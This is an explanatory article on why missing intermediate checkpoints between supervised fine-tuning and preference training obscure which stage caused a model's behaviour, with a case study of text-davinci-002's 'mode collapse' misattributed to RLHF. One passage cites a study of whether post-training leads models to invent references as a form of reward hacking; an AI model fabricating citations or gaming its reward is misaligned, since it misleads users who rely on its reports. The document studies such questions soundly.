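# Missing checkpoints between supervised fine-tuning and preference training

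## Training stages, checkpoints and what a missing one hides

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages, each with its own data and target, and usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, when a stage ends. The version that people use is the final model, and the sequence of checkpoints that leads to it is its lineage.

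Checkpoints help show which training stage produced a behavior. If a model agrees with its users too readily, testing it before and after a stage shows whether the habit grew during that stage. But most developers who publish weights publish only the first and last checkpoints. The missing ones include the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, and preference training, which trains it on comparisons between responses. Without that checkpoint, an outsider can see that a behavior changed but not during which stage.

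### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Developers train the network to predict each next token in a huge and varied body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text to pretrain its larger OLMo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights.

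Midtraining is a late, shorter part of pretraining on selected data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says the model still predicts the next token. OLMo 3's midtraining ran to 100 billion tokens. About 6 percent were instructions with answers, some of them from the fine-tuning data of an earlier project, Tülu 3, and roughly 8 percent were thinking traces, which are step-by-step reasoning written by other models. When Ettinger and colleagues tried one midtraining mix with and without this material, at equal length, the base model's average score was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without. So a base model may already have been trained in skills that people tend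 to credit to later stages.

Post-training is everything after the base model, and it normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the model on prompts with example answers, raising the probability that it reproduces those answers. People or other models can write the answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of about 939,000 prompts used to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The set generally kept existing answers by humans or leading models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the others. A model that supplies answers is called a teacher model, and the model trained on them can pick up its habits. The model saved at the end of SFT, called the SFT checkpoint, can already follow instructions and hold a conversation.

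Preference training starts from the SFT checkpoint and uses judgments that one answer is better than another. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher score, then train the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to the SFT checkpoint. Training then maximizes the reward minus β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the checkpoint, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

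Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and q for the probability that the SFT checkpoint gives to it. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, DPO maximizes

log σ( β log [p(c)/q(c)] − β log [p(r)/q(r)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value rises when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, relative to where both stood after SFT. In both methods, then, the SFT checkpoint acts as the reference model, the fixed point against which training measures its own changes. An outsider who lacks that checkpoint has no q and cannot work out what preference training did to any particular answer. When the stage ends there is another checkpoint, which in Tülu 3 carries the label DPO.

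Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last and produces the final model. It keeps the RLHF formula but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, a correct answer received 10 points and a wrong one received none. The prompts were about 30,000 mathematics problems and checkable instructions, such as writing a required number of paragraphs. For OLMo 3's reasoning model, about a fifth of the prompts at this stage were general chat, and another language model graded the answers, so the RLVR stage included something close to preference training.

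Some lineages don't follow this order. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running RLVR directly on two SFT checkpoints, one for a plain chat model and one for a reasoning model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training. An outsider then has one fewer stage to disentangle, if they know it was skipped.

### One equation, several unknowns

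Let B be the rate at which the base model shows some behavior, S the rate after SFT, P the rate after preference training and F the rate in the final model. Then

F − B = (S − B) + (P − S) + (F − P)

The equation holds for any numbers because S and P cancel out, so it applies to benchmark scores and the log-probability of a single word as well as to percentages. Measuring only B and F gives the total change on the left side but leaves the three changes on the right unknown. Each testable intermediate checkpoint removes one unknown, so a lineage with three post-training stages needs two intermediate checkpoints.

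In a toy example with invented numbers and only two training stages, an unwanted behavior appears in 10 percent of the base model's answers and 30 percent of the final model's. Either SFT or preference training could account for the whole 20-point rise. SFT could also have raised the rate to 50 percent, and preference training could then have reversed half of that increase. In that case, an outsider who blamed preference training for the rise would be wrong, because that stage lowered the rate. The rate at the SFT checkpoint could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the SFT change could be anywhere from −10 to +90 points.

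Such cancellations occur in real model lineages. The AlpacaEval benchmark counts how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. On this benchmark, the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 reasoning model scored 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO. Its score then fell to 74.2 after the first round of reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after a longer one, which produced the version released as OLMo 3.1. Someone with only the SFT and OLMo 3.1 checkpoints would have measured no change. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that scores from repeated runs of this benchmark have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so random variation in scoring is unlikely to explain a rise of 9.5 points and an equal fall.

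The sum also assumes that every checkpoint is tested the same way, which is difficult with base models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on early checkpoints, gave base models eight worked examples in the prompt because they could not reliably follow a bare instruction. It gave the post-trained models none. This is a sensible way to score each model fairly, but the difference between a base model's score and a post-trained model's score then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. The problem is worse for a behavior such as flattery, because the worked examples may themselves suggest how to behave.

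### Three meanings of "this stage introduced the behavior"

A stage attribution is a claim about which training stage introduced or changed a behavior. People use "introduced" to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

In its weakest sense, the word means that the behavior is first measurable after the stage. Showing this requires a checkpoint from each side of the stage and the same test on both. The result still depends on how sensitive the test is. Suppose that SFT leads a model to use a stock phrase in one answer out of 50, and preference training then raises that to one in three. A researcher who reads 20 answers from the SFT checkpoint has about a two-thirds chance of missing the phrase and concluding that it first appeared in preference training. This pattern is plausible. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes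 preference training after SFT as usually re-ranking behaviors that SFT has already made available.

A stronger claim is that the stage's data or method caused the behavior. Showing this requires retraining the stage with one part of its data or method changed and everything else the same. Lambert and colleagues did this with the safety examples in their SFT data. The 8-billion-weight model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests when trained with those examples and 74.7 without them, while most other scores barely changed. The examples therefore account for about 18 points, and the remaining 74.7 must come from the other fine-tuning data or the base model.

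Researchers can vary the training method in the same way. Ettinger and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight SFT checkpoint in two ways on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Further SFT on these answers lowered the checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO raised it from 70.3 to 72.9, using the same answers as the chosen ones and answers from a far weaker Qwen model as the rejected ones. Both runs used the Qwen3 32B answers, so the gain must have come from the contrast with the weaker model's answers.

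The claim may also be counterfactual, that the final model would lack the behavior if the developer had skipped the stage. The evidence for this claim is a training rerun that omits the stage but keeps all later ones. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the smaller OLMo 3 reasoning model. The scores below are for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

| Stages after the base model | ZebraLogic | GPQA |
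|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9 | 45.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| SFT, RLVR | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 62.9 | 50.2 |

DPO raised the score on the logic puzzles by 2.7 points, but the final model does no better for it, because RLVR reaches the same level starting from the SFT checkpoint. On the science questions, DPO added 2.8 points when it ran, but leaving it out lowered the final score by 7.5 points. In both cases the changes measured at each stage add up correctly to the total, but they don't show what would happen if a stage were removed.

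These figures are uncertain because they come from single runs, and GPQA scores vary by about 1.5 points from one evaluation to the next. Training adds more variation. When Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter SFT model three times, changing only the random seed, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The two RLVR runs in the table also used somewhat different problems, because the team had filtered out those that each starting model found easy, but the SFT model did about equally well with either set. The 7.5-point gap is probably real, but differences of two or three points may be noise.

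Other work supports the view that a stage's effect depends on the model it starts from. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied RLVR to checkpoints from SFT and to checkpoints from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student on text the student wrote. After 260 steps, the SFT group scored between 33.4 and 36.8 percent and the distillation group between 38.5 and 43.1 percent. The SFT group had stalled by step 100, while the distillation group was still improving. A claim such as "RLVR adds five points" is therefore incomplete without the starting checkpoint.

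### Causes and remedies

People who ask why a chatbot gives a certain answer, such as a recommendation to see a doctor after every health question, usually want to find a cause that somebody could act on. If the habit comes from SFT, the cause is in the example answers and the teacher model that wrote them, and developers can fix it by rewriting or removing the examples. If it comes from preference training, the example answers may be fine, and the problem lies with whoever compared the answers or with the instructions they followed. Developers then need new comparisons. If the habit comes from pretraining text, they need different text or later training that works against it.

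The preferences used in preference training need not come from people. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. For OLMo 3's reasoning model, nobody judged the individual pairs; the developers took the larger Qwen model's answer as the better one. A critic who correctly traced an odd answer in that model to preference training would therefore be wrong to blame the taste of human annotators.

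The remedies also differ greatly in how much compute they need. The first 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 of which went to pretraining, including midtraining, on as many as 1,024 processors. A full set of DPO trial runs took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run. It makes sense to rule out the stages that need the least compute first, but this requires the checkpoints between them. Repairing one stage may still not be enough, since the same data can appear in several. OLMo 3's midtraining mix contains 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples. If an unwanted habit came from those examples, the base model would still have been trained on them after they were deleted from the SFT data.

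## What developers release

What a developer publishes determines how much of a lineage an outsider can test. Releases fall into four groups: no weights, the final model only, the base and final models, and a model from every stage.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 belong to the first group. Customers send prompts to the company's servers and receive text, but cannot run the base model or any checkpoint between it and the product. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, places the most capable language models in this group.

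Developers in the second group publish only the finished model. OpenAI's GPT OSS and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 probably belong here. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database hosted at Radboud University, listed the base model of both as "unspecified" in August 2026. A year earlier, the index had named a base model for the previous Kimi model, which suggests that Moonshot AI now discloses less. The "unspecified" label is weak evidence, though, because Alibaba's Qwen also has it, and Alibaba has published base models for several generations of Qwen.

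Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B are in the third group, with a base and a final model for each. Newer releases follow the same pattern. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares 14 pairs of base and final models, including models from Google's Gemma 4, Mistral's Ministral 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the final models, which may combine SFT, preference training and RLVR in unknown proportions. Outsiders therefore don't know how many training stages separate each base model from its final version, or how much each stage changed the model.

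The fourth group publishes a model after each main stage. The table gives the main examples, where B means billion weights. The OLMo 3 row comes from the developer's own model card, *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the Apertus row comes from the developers' report by Xu and colleagues. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo 2 models and the smaller Tülu 3. The other rows come from *CoopShift*, a study by Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) of how models cooperate in games.

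| Family | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Later checkpoints, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B, 70B) | Meta's Llama 3.1 | SFT | DPO, final (RLVR) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) | OLMo 2 | SFT | DPO, Instruct; the 1B model also has an RLVR1 checkpoint before Instruct |
| OLMo 3 Think (7B, 32B) | OLMo 3 | Think-SFT | Think-DPO, Think; at 32B there are two final models, 3 and 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (7B), OLMo 3.1 Instruct (32B) | OLMo 3 | Instruct-SFT | Instruct-DPO, Instruct |
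| Apertus 1.5 (8B) | Apertus 1.5 | SFT | RL, DPO, final |
| Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 | SFT | RL, final (DPO) |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | SmolLM2 | sft-only | Instruct (DPO) |
| Zephyr (7B) | Mistral 7B | mistral-7b-sft-beta | zephyr-7b-beta (DPO) |
| InternLM2 (7B) | internlm2-base-7b | chat-7b-sft | chat-7b (RLHF) |
| DeepSeekMath (7B) | DeepSeekMath base | Instruct | RL |
| Nemotron-Cascade (8B) | Alibaba's Qwen3 8B | SFT | RLHF, further reinforcement learning |

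The largest models here have 70 billion weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models, whose developers also publish data and code, still perform worse than models released with only their weights. Evidence about individual training stages therefore comes mostly from models much weaker than the strongest ones.

### No index counts stage checkpoints

Most developers who publish weights probably publish only those of the base and final models, but the main transparency indexes don't measure this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has 100 indicators. One covers whether the developer discloses all stages of development, and another covers whether the model's weights are open. None covers checkpoints between stages. The European index rates the weights of the base and final models but has no category for anything in between.

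A third audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), checked the pretraining documentation of 41 models from 17 families. It didn't cover post-training, including SFT checkpoints. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. These results are evidence against the assumption that developers disclose more with each release.

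Open weights are also a poor guide to how much else a developer discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights, while IBM scored 95.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Studies that need stage checkpoints repeatedly use the same few model families, especially Tülu and OLMo, while the European index lists more than 100 models. Researchers may prefer families they already know, so this pattern supports the claim that most models lack public stage checkpoints but doesn't establish a percentage.

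### Names that mislead

Most of the models in the table are on Hugging Face, where researchers often choose them by name, but the names follow no common rule. "Instruct" means the model after RLVR in OLMo 2 and the model after DPO in SmolLM2. In DeepSeekMath it means the SFT checkpoint, and the model after reinforcement learning is labeled "RL". A researcher who mistook DeepSeekMath Instruct for the final model and compared it with the base might credit reinforcement learning with a change that happened during SFT.

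A model name without a suffix doesn't reliably indicate the training stage either. In Tülu 3 it refers to the final model, but in the older Tülu 2 it refers to the model before DPO. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint is called mistral-7b-sft-beta. The name omits "Zephyr" and makes the checkpoint look like a product of Mistral, which made the base model, but a Hugging Face team published it.

Apertus 1.5 has clear labels, but its reinforcement learning stage comes between SFT and DPO, which is unusual. Anyone who assumed the usual order and subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score would credit DPO with the effect of both stages. The reinforcement learning stage was substantial. In it, the 8B model wrote roughly one million answers to problems in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and other fields, and programs checked the answers.

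The final 8B and 70B Apertus models also come from different stages of training. After DPO, the 8B model went through self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which another model comments on an answer in light of the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles. Training then moves the 8B model toward the probabilities it would give with those comments in its prompt. The 70B model skipped this stage, so its final version corresponds to the 8B model's DPO checkpoint. Differences between the two final models may therefore come from size or from training.

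In early trials, SDPO made the 70B model worse, most visibly at mathematics, so the team dropped it. After the release, Xu and colleagues traced the loss to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which had different settings in the DPO and SDPO runs. With the settings corrected, SDPO improved adherence to the charter by 2.4 percent and barely changed most other scores. The team could measure the loss because it had the checkpoints from before and after SDPO, but it still needed a corrected run to find the cause. More generally, a change measured across a training stage may come from how the stage was run rather than from the training method.

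*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) examines seven published descendants of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, including Meta's own Instruct model and the three Tülu 3 checkpoints. Despite the shared base model, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint is not a substitute for the SFT checkpoint that Meta has not published. Ai2 trained it on different examples, and Meta's Instruct model was not trained from it. Subtracting the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint from Meta's Instruct model therefore doesn't isolate Meta's preference training.

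### When there is no single SFT checkpoint

The sum in the previous section assumed that each kind of training happens once. A developer may instead alternate SFT and preference training. Suppose there are two rounds, with rates S₁ and P₁ after the two stages of the first round and S₂ and P₂ after those of the second. Then

P₂ − B = (S₁ − B) + (P₁ − S₁) + (S₂ − P₁) + (P₂ − S₂)

The contribution of SFT is the first term plus the third. If the developer published only the second SFT checkpoint, an outsider could calculate S₂ − B, but that difference would include the effect of the first round of preference training. If the developer published only the first SFT checkpoint, an outsider could not separate the second round of SFT from preference training. Separating the two methods requires all three intermediate checkpoints.

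A developer can also train several models from the same starting point and average their weights, so that no single training run produces the final model. Its behavior isn't necessarily midway between that of the original models, because a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights.

Apertus 1.5 has a milder version of the problem. The team ran ordinary SFT and then a second SFT stage on long documents, but it lists one SFT repository for each model size. It started reinforcement learning from a selected checkpoint in the second stage, after 4,200 steps for the 8B model and 2,700 for the 70B model. A researcher who wants the exact starting point has to match the published weights to those steps.

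The 70B model went through DPO in two parts. The first used a fixed set of answer pairs. In the second, online DPO, the model wrote eight new answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the most and least helpful. The listed repositories include no checkpoint from between the two parts. Online DPO is also harder to repeat than ordinary DPO because the pairs depend on the model being trained, so someone who started from a slightly different checkpoint would train on different pairs.

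Other lineages have several checkpoints that could count as the SFT checkpoint, or none. Ai2 provides checkpoints saved during the SFT stage of OLMo 3.1 as well as the final SFT model. It trained RL-Zero, an experimental line of OLMo 3, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so that line has no SFT checkpoint.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so tracing a behavior to its source can require checkpoints from both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, for example, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. If it learned a verbal habit from those answers, its own checkpoints would show when the habit appeared, but not whether DeepSeek-R1 had acquired it in SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning. Using many teachers adds more models to check. Xu and colleagues collected answers from 24 models, with between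 0.5 billion and 675 billion weights, for the fixed DPO pairs of the 70B Apertus model.

### Which model is the base?

It can be just as unclear which pretrained model an SFT checkpoint was trained from. Shanghai AI Laboratory published two pretrained InternLM2 models with 7 billion weights, internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b. The second had extra pretraining, but the SFT checkpoint's documentation lists the first as its parent. Liu and colleagues checked this and used the correct parent.

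There was less choice for SmolLM2. The SFT checkpoint's listed parent is a version that can handle longer texts (about 8,000 tokens), but the comparison uses the ordinary published base model. Any difference between those two base models therefore counts as an effect of SFT. The difference may be small, since both are versions of the same 1.7-billion-weight model, but the comparison can't show that.

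A "base" may be another developer's finished, post-trained model. The European index lists Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base of NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the base of Skywork-OR1. Comparing either model with its base measures only what the second developer added.

OLMo 3's base model had already trained on some of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples during midtraining, so the difference S − B leaves out whatever it learned from them at that stage. A small difference could mean either that example answers have little influence on a behavior or that most of their influence came earlier.

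For OLMo 3, a researcher can look at the data and judge which reading is more likely. This is impossible for most models with open weights. Islam and Zaman's audit included 27 models whose developers published weights but little else. None met the standard for disclosing which kinds of text made up the pretraining data, or the standard for describing the data well enough for others to rebuild it. Two of these developers could publish equally well-labeled base models, one trained on plain web text and the other on millions of worked answers, and an outsider might not know which was which.

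### Reasons for releasing and withholding

The developers who publish every stage say they do so for research and accountability. Ai2 describes OLMo as a series meant to enable the science of language models. Xu and colleagues published a repository for each stage so that others could inspect each checkpoint in the lineage. They also have a political aim, since they present open models from public institutions as an alternative to dependence on a few providers.

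The reasons for withholding stages are inferred, not stated by developers. The simplest is lack of demand. Most users want the finished model, companies that plan to do their own training may want the base, and the SFT checkpoint mainly interests researchers. Each additional model also needs documentation and a license, and people may mistake it for the finished product. These burdens are small compared with training, but a developer who sees no benefit in a release has little reason to take them on.

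Developers may also withhold SFT checkpoints for competitive reasons. A checkpoint would help rivals work out how much of a model's quality came from its example answers and how much from later training. A company that had spent heavily on human comparisons might not want to reveal how much those comparisons had helped.

Safety is a weaker explanation for withholding an SFT checkpoint when a company already publishes the base model, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. An SFT checkpoint also isn't always less safe than the final model. DPO raised the safety score of the Apertus models by 3.9 points at 8B and 5.4 at 70B, but Ai2's safety average for OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct fell from 92.1 after SFT to 89.5 in the final model. Developers who worry about misuse can also restrict access, as the Apertus team does by requiring people to accept its usage policy before downloading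 a checkpoint from any stage.

### Research with and without the checkpoints

Some research doesn't need the missing checkpoints. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* examines whether base models catch up with post-trained ones when both get many attempts at a problem. This question concerns post-training as a whole, so the comparison doesn't require the training recipe.

Other questions can't be answered with closed models at all. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. Closed products may invent references at different rates, but they also differ in pretraining data, size and much else. None comes with its own base model, so statistics can't separate the effect of post-training from these other differences. The study therefore uses four checkpoints each from the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3 and the 13B version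 of OLMo 2. The gap it describes, a missing base model, is more basic than a missing SFT checkpoint.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. On average across the model families, post-training made the answers worse at telling the two apart. Three of the models, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, came with checkpoints from each stage. In two of these, Laubrock found that the change happened during SFT, and could then swap layers between the base model and the SFT checkpoint to locate it in the network. For Qwen3 8B and the two Gemma 3 models, Laubrock could compare only the base and final models.

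## text-davinci-002: a behavior credited to the wrong training method

Laubrock could trace a change to SFT because the developers had published and labeled a model from each stage. In 2022, people who studied OpenAI's models had only product names and scattered documentation. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a form of supervised fine-tuning, but many of these people believed it had used RLHF, and they blamed RLHF for the model's odd behavior.

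*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described these habits in detail. The pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the post on November 8 as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In it, janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older OpenAI base model, and found that text-davinci-002 often repeated nearly the same answer where davinci's answers varied. The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, which are prone to producing the same few outputs.

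### What janus observed

OpenAI ran both models on its own servers but showed customers the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This let janus measure how strongly each model favored an answer without collecting thousands of samples.

One prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even spread would give each of the 101 numbers a probability of about 1 percent. davinci came fairly close to that, with a slight bias toward 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger bias toward 97. On other prompts, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 percent. Small changes in wording usually didn't change which number was most likely.

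People are bad at choosing random numbers, so the model might have been imitating a person. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the number came from a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favored the highest number. A reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave six a probability of more than 73 percent, compared with about 17 percent for a fair die. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its choices more evenly than davinci did.

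Another prompt was "Are bugs real?" In janus's samples, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent. janus then changed words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, and in one case it still ended with exactly the same sentence as before.

This example was less extreme than it looked. Another reader measured the probabilities of the openings and found about 36 percent for the one that led to "there is no simple answer" and about 50 percent for those that led to a plain yes. The two findings are compatible, because a model can spread probability across several openings and still give one continuation almost all of the probability after each opening. But anyone who saw only janus's samples could easily have overestimated how often the evasive answer appeared.

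janus also considered a simpler explanation, that training had just lowered the model's temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, a token with probability p is chosen in proportion to p^(1/T), so a low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier but never changes their order. The order of text-davinci-002's favorite numbers, however, seemed unrelated to davinci's. Raising the temperature to 1.4 also made little difference to the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. Training had apparently changed which answers the model preferred as well as how strongly it preferred them.

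### The correction

By November 19, janus had heard from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus added a correction at the top of the post, removed "due to RLHF" from the title and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post gave RLHF as the cause.

OpenAI identified the method as FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", in its model index for researchers. The index defined FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It also grouped the models into generations, as follows.

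| Model | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | Base model |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Base model, trained on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |

OpenAI later stated the distinction in its customer documentation too. A copy of its models page in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023) describes text-davinci-002 as "trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning".

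It is unclear when the index first appeared. A participant in *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, an online dispute from 2025, dates it to October 2022, which would mean the answer was public before janus posted. But the version that lists text-davinci-003 probably appeared in late November or later, because OpenAI released that model around November 28.

FeedME is supervised fine-tuning, but human labelers decide which of the sampled answers become training examples. Some researchers would therefore call this part of FeedME a kind of reinforcement learning, and a few use "RLHF" broadly enough to include it. By that definition, janus's original claim was not wrong. The methods still differ in an important way. In RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers for scoring during training. FeedME, as OpenAI describes it, trains on a collection of answers that labelers have already selected, and leaves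 out low-rated ones.

### How the error arose

Much of the confusion began with OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which introduced the InstructGPT models. The main text said that these models were now the default on OpenAI's service and that RLHF was the core technique behind them. The accompanying paper described the full procedure, SFT followed by RLHF, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the default models had been trained this way.

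According to a footnote, however, the models that customers could use were "updated versions" made with the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe in a later publication. The footnote did not name the method or the models. janus found the footnote only on the day of the correction, and took it to cover both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

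Theory also gave good reason to suspect RLHF. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of next tokens in its data, so it doesn't favor putting high probability on one number when many are equally likely. Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers, and the simplest way to score well may be to repeat one of them. janus later wrote that this fit between theory and observation had increased confidence that RLHF was the cause.

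Other people's silence also reinforced the mistake. Over several months, janus had discussed the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. But most of them had probably relied on the same announcement, so their silence was not independent evidence. An employee who knew the training method might also have been unable to discuss it.

A labeled SFT model from the same lineage would have made the mistake much easier to catch. If it had shown the same preference for 97, RLHF could not have introduced that preference. OpenAI offered davinci-instruct-beta, which the index identified as an SFT model, but it belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Outsiders didn't know that text-davinci-002 belonged to a newer generation, because OpenAI had not yet made the name GPT-3.5 public, so they were also comparing it with the wrong base model.

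People still disagree about whether OpenAI misled people deliberately. *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* accuses the company of letting a false impression stand for ten months, and challenges others to name anyone who read the documents correctly at the time. A reply in the same discussion says that OpenAI never explicitly claimed text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, though it also did little as an organization to correct the impression. The footnote makes it hard to argue that OpenAI lied outright, but in it OpenAI disclosed only that the method was different, which was not enough for readers to work out what a behavior came from.

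### What survived the correction

The measurements were still valid, because text-davinci-002 did prefer 97 regardless of how OpenAI had trained it. But the claim that RLHF had directly caused the preference no longer held, and neither did any argument that used this model as evidence about RLHF.

The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse in other models. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes an OpenAI summarization model that was trained for too long against a reward model and then wrote its summaries to one template, with recurring spelling mistakes. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, told janus about another model, which was rewarded for positive sentiment and steered every story toward a wedding party. Both models were over-optimized, so these cases don't show that a normal amount of RLHF has the same effect.

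RLHF could also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said the highly rated samples for FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been through RLHF and already favored certain answers, text-davinci-002 could have learned to favor them too by training on their samples. It would then have acquired the behavior through SFT, even though the behavior originated in another model's RLHF. Leike didn't say how the earlier models had been trained, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

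### The follow-up with an RLHF model

The release of text-davinci-003 gave researchers a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023), Conjecture researchers compared it with text-davinci-002 and the base model code-davinci-002, mostly by asking the models for random numbers.

Their measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. If pᵢ is the probability of token i, the entropy in bits is

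H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An even spread over the numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If one number has a probability of 70 percent and the other hundred share the rest evenly, the entropy falls to about 2.9 bits. OpenAI's service did not report the probability of every token, so the researchers added error bars showing the highest entropy the missing tokens could produce.

The RLHF model did not share text-davinci-002's preference for 97. The researchers then compared the models' entropy on four prompts, two from janus's post and two that imitated a computer's command line. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. They concluded that fine-tuning had probably narrowed text-davinci-002's answers on janus's two prompts, but that there was no good evidence that RLHF generally narrows answers more than SFT does.

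They also retested one of janus's stories, about a lawyer for the Google chatbot LaMDA. In text-davinci-002's versions, the narrator kept leaving soon after the story began, which janus thought was too odd to have come from the training examples. The researchers gave davinci a similar opening, and in six of the first ten attempts the story ended with someone leaving. Most of the other attempts got stuck repeating the same text. The test used a temperature of 0.3, which reduces variety, so it doesn't establish that davinci's stories varied as little as text-davinci-002's. But it suggests that the opening made this ending likely even without post-training.

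The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF explained the results, because it limits how much entropy a model can lose. Ordinary SFT usually has no such penalty. But they acknowledged that the mathematical limit may be too loose to matter in practice. The penalty also normally keeps the model close to its SFT checkpoint, not to the base model as their argument assumed. If SFT had already narrowed the model's range of answers, the penalty would help keep it narrow.

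The first version of the comparison used davinci as the base, and on one prompt davinci had the lowest entropy of the three models. Readers raised several objections, including that the correct base was code-davinci-002. After the researchers switched to that base, they no longer found a prompt on which the base clearly had the lowest entropy.

A more serious objection was that the entropy of a single token can miss the sameness that people notice. A model could vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding. One commenter found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 in poetry. It kept producing rhymed, sentimental verse even when asked for something else, while text-davinci-002 changed topic and form easily. This was one user's impression, without counts, but it ranks the two models in the opposite order from the number test. The researchers had tried to measure the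 similarity of whole answers with an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, but gave up because the embedding model placed similar answers far apart.

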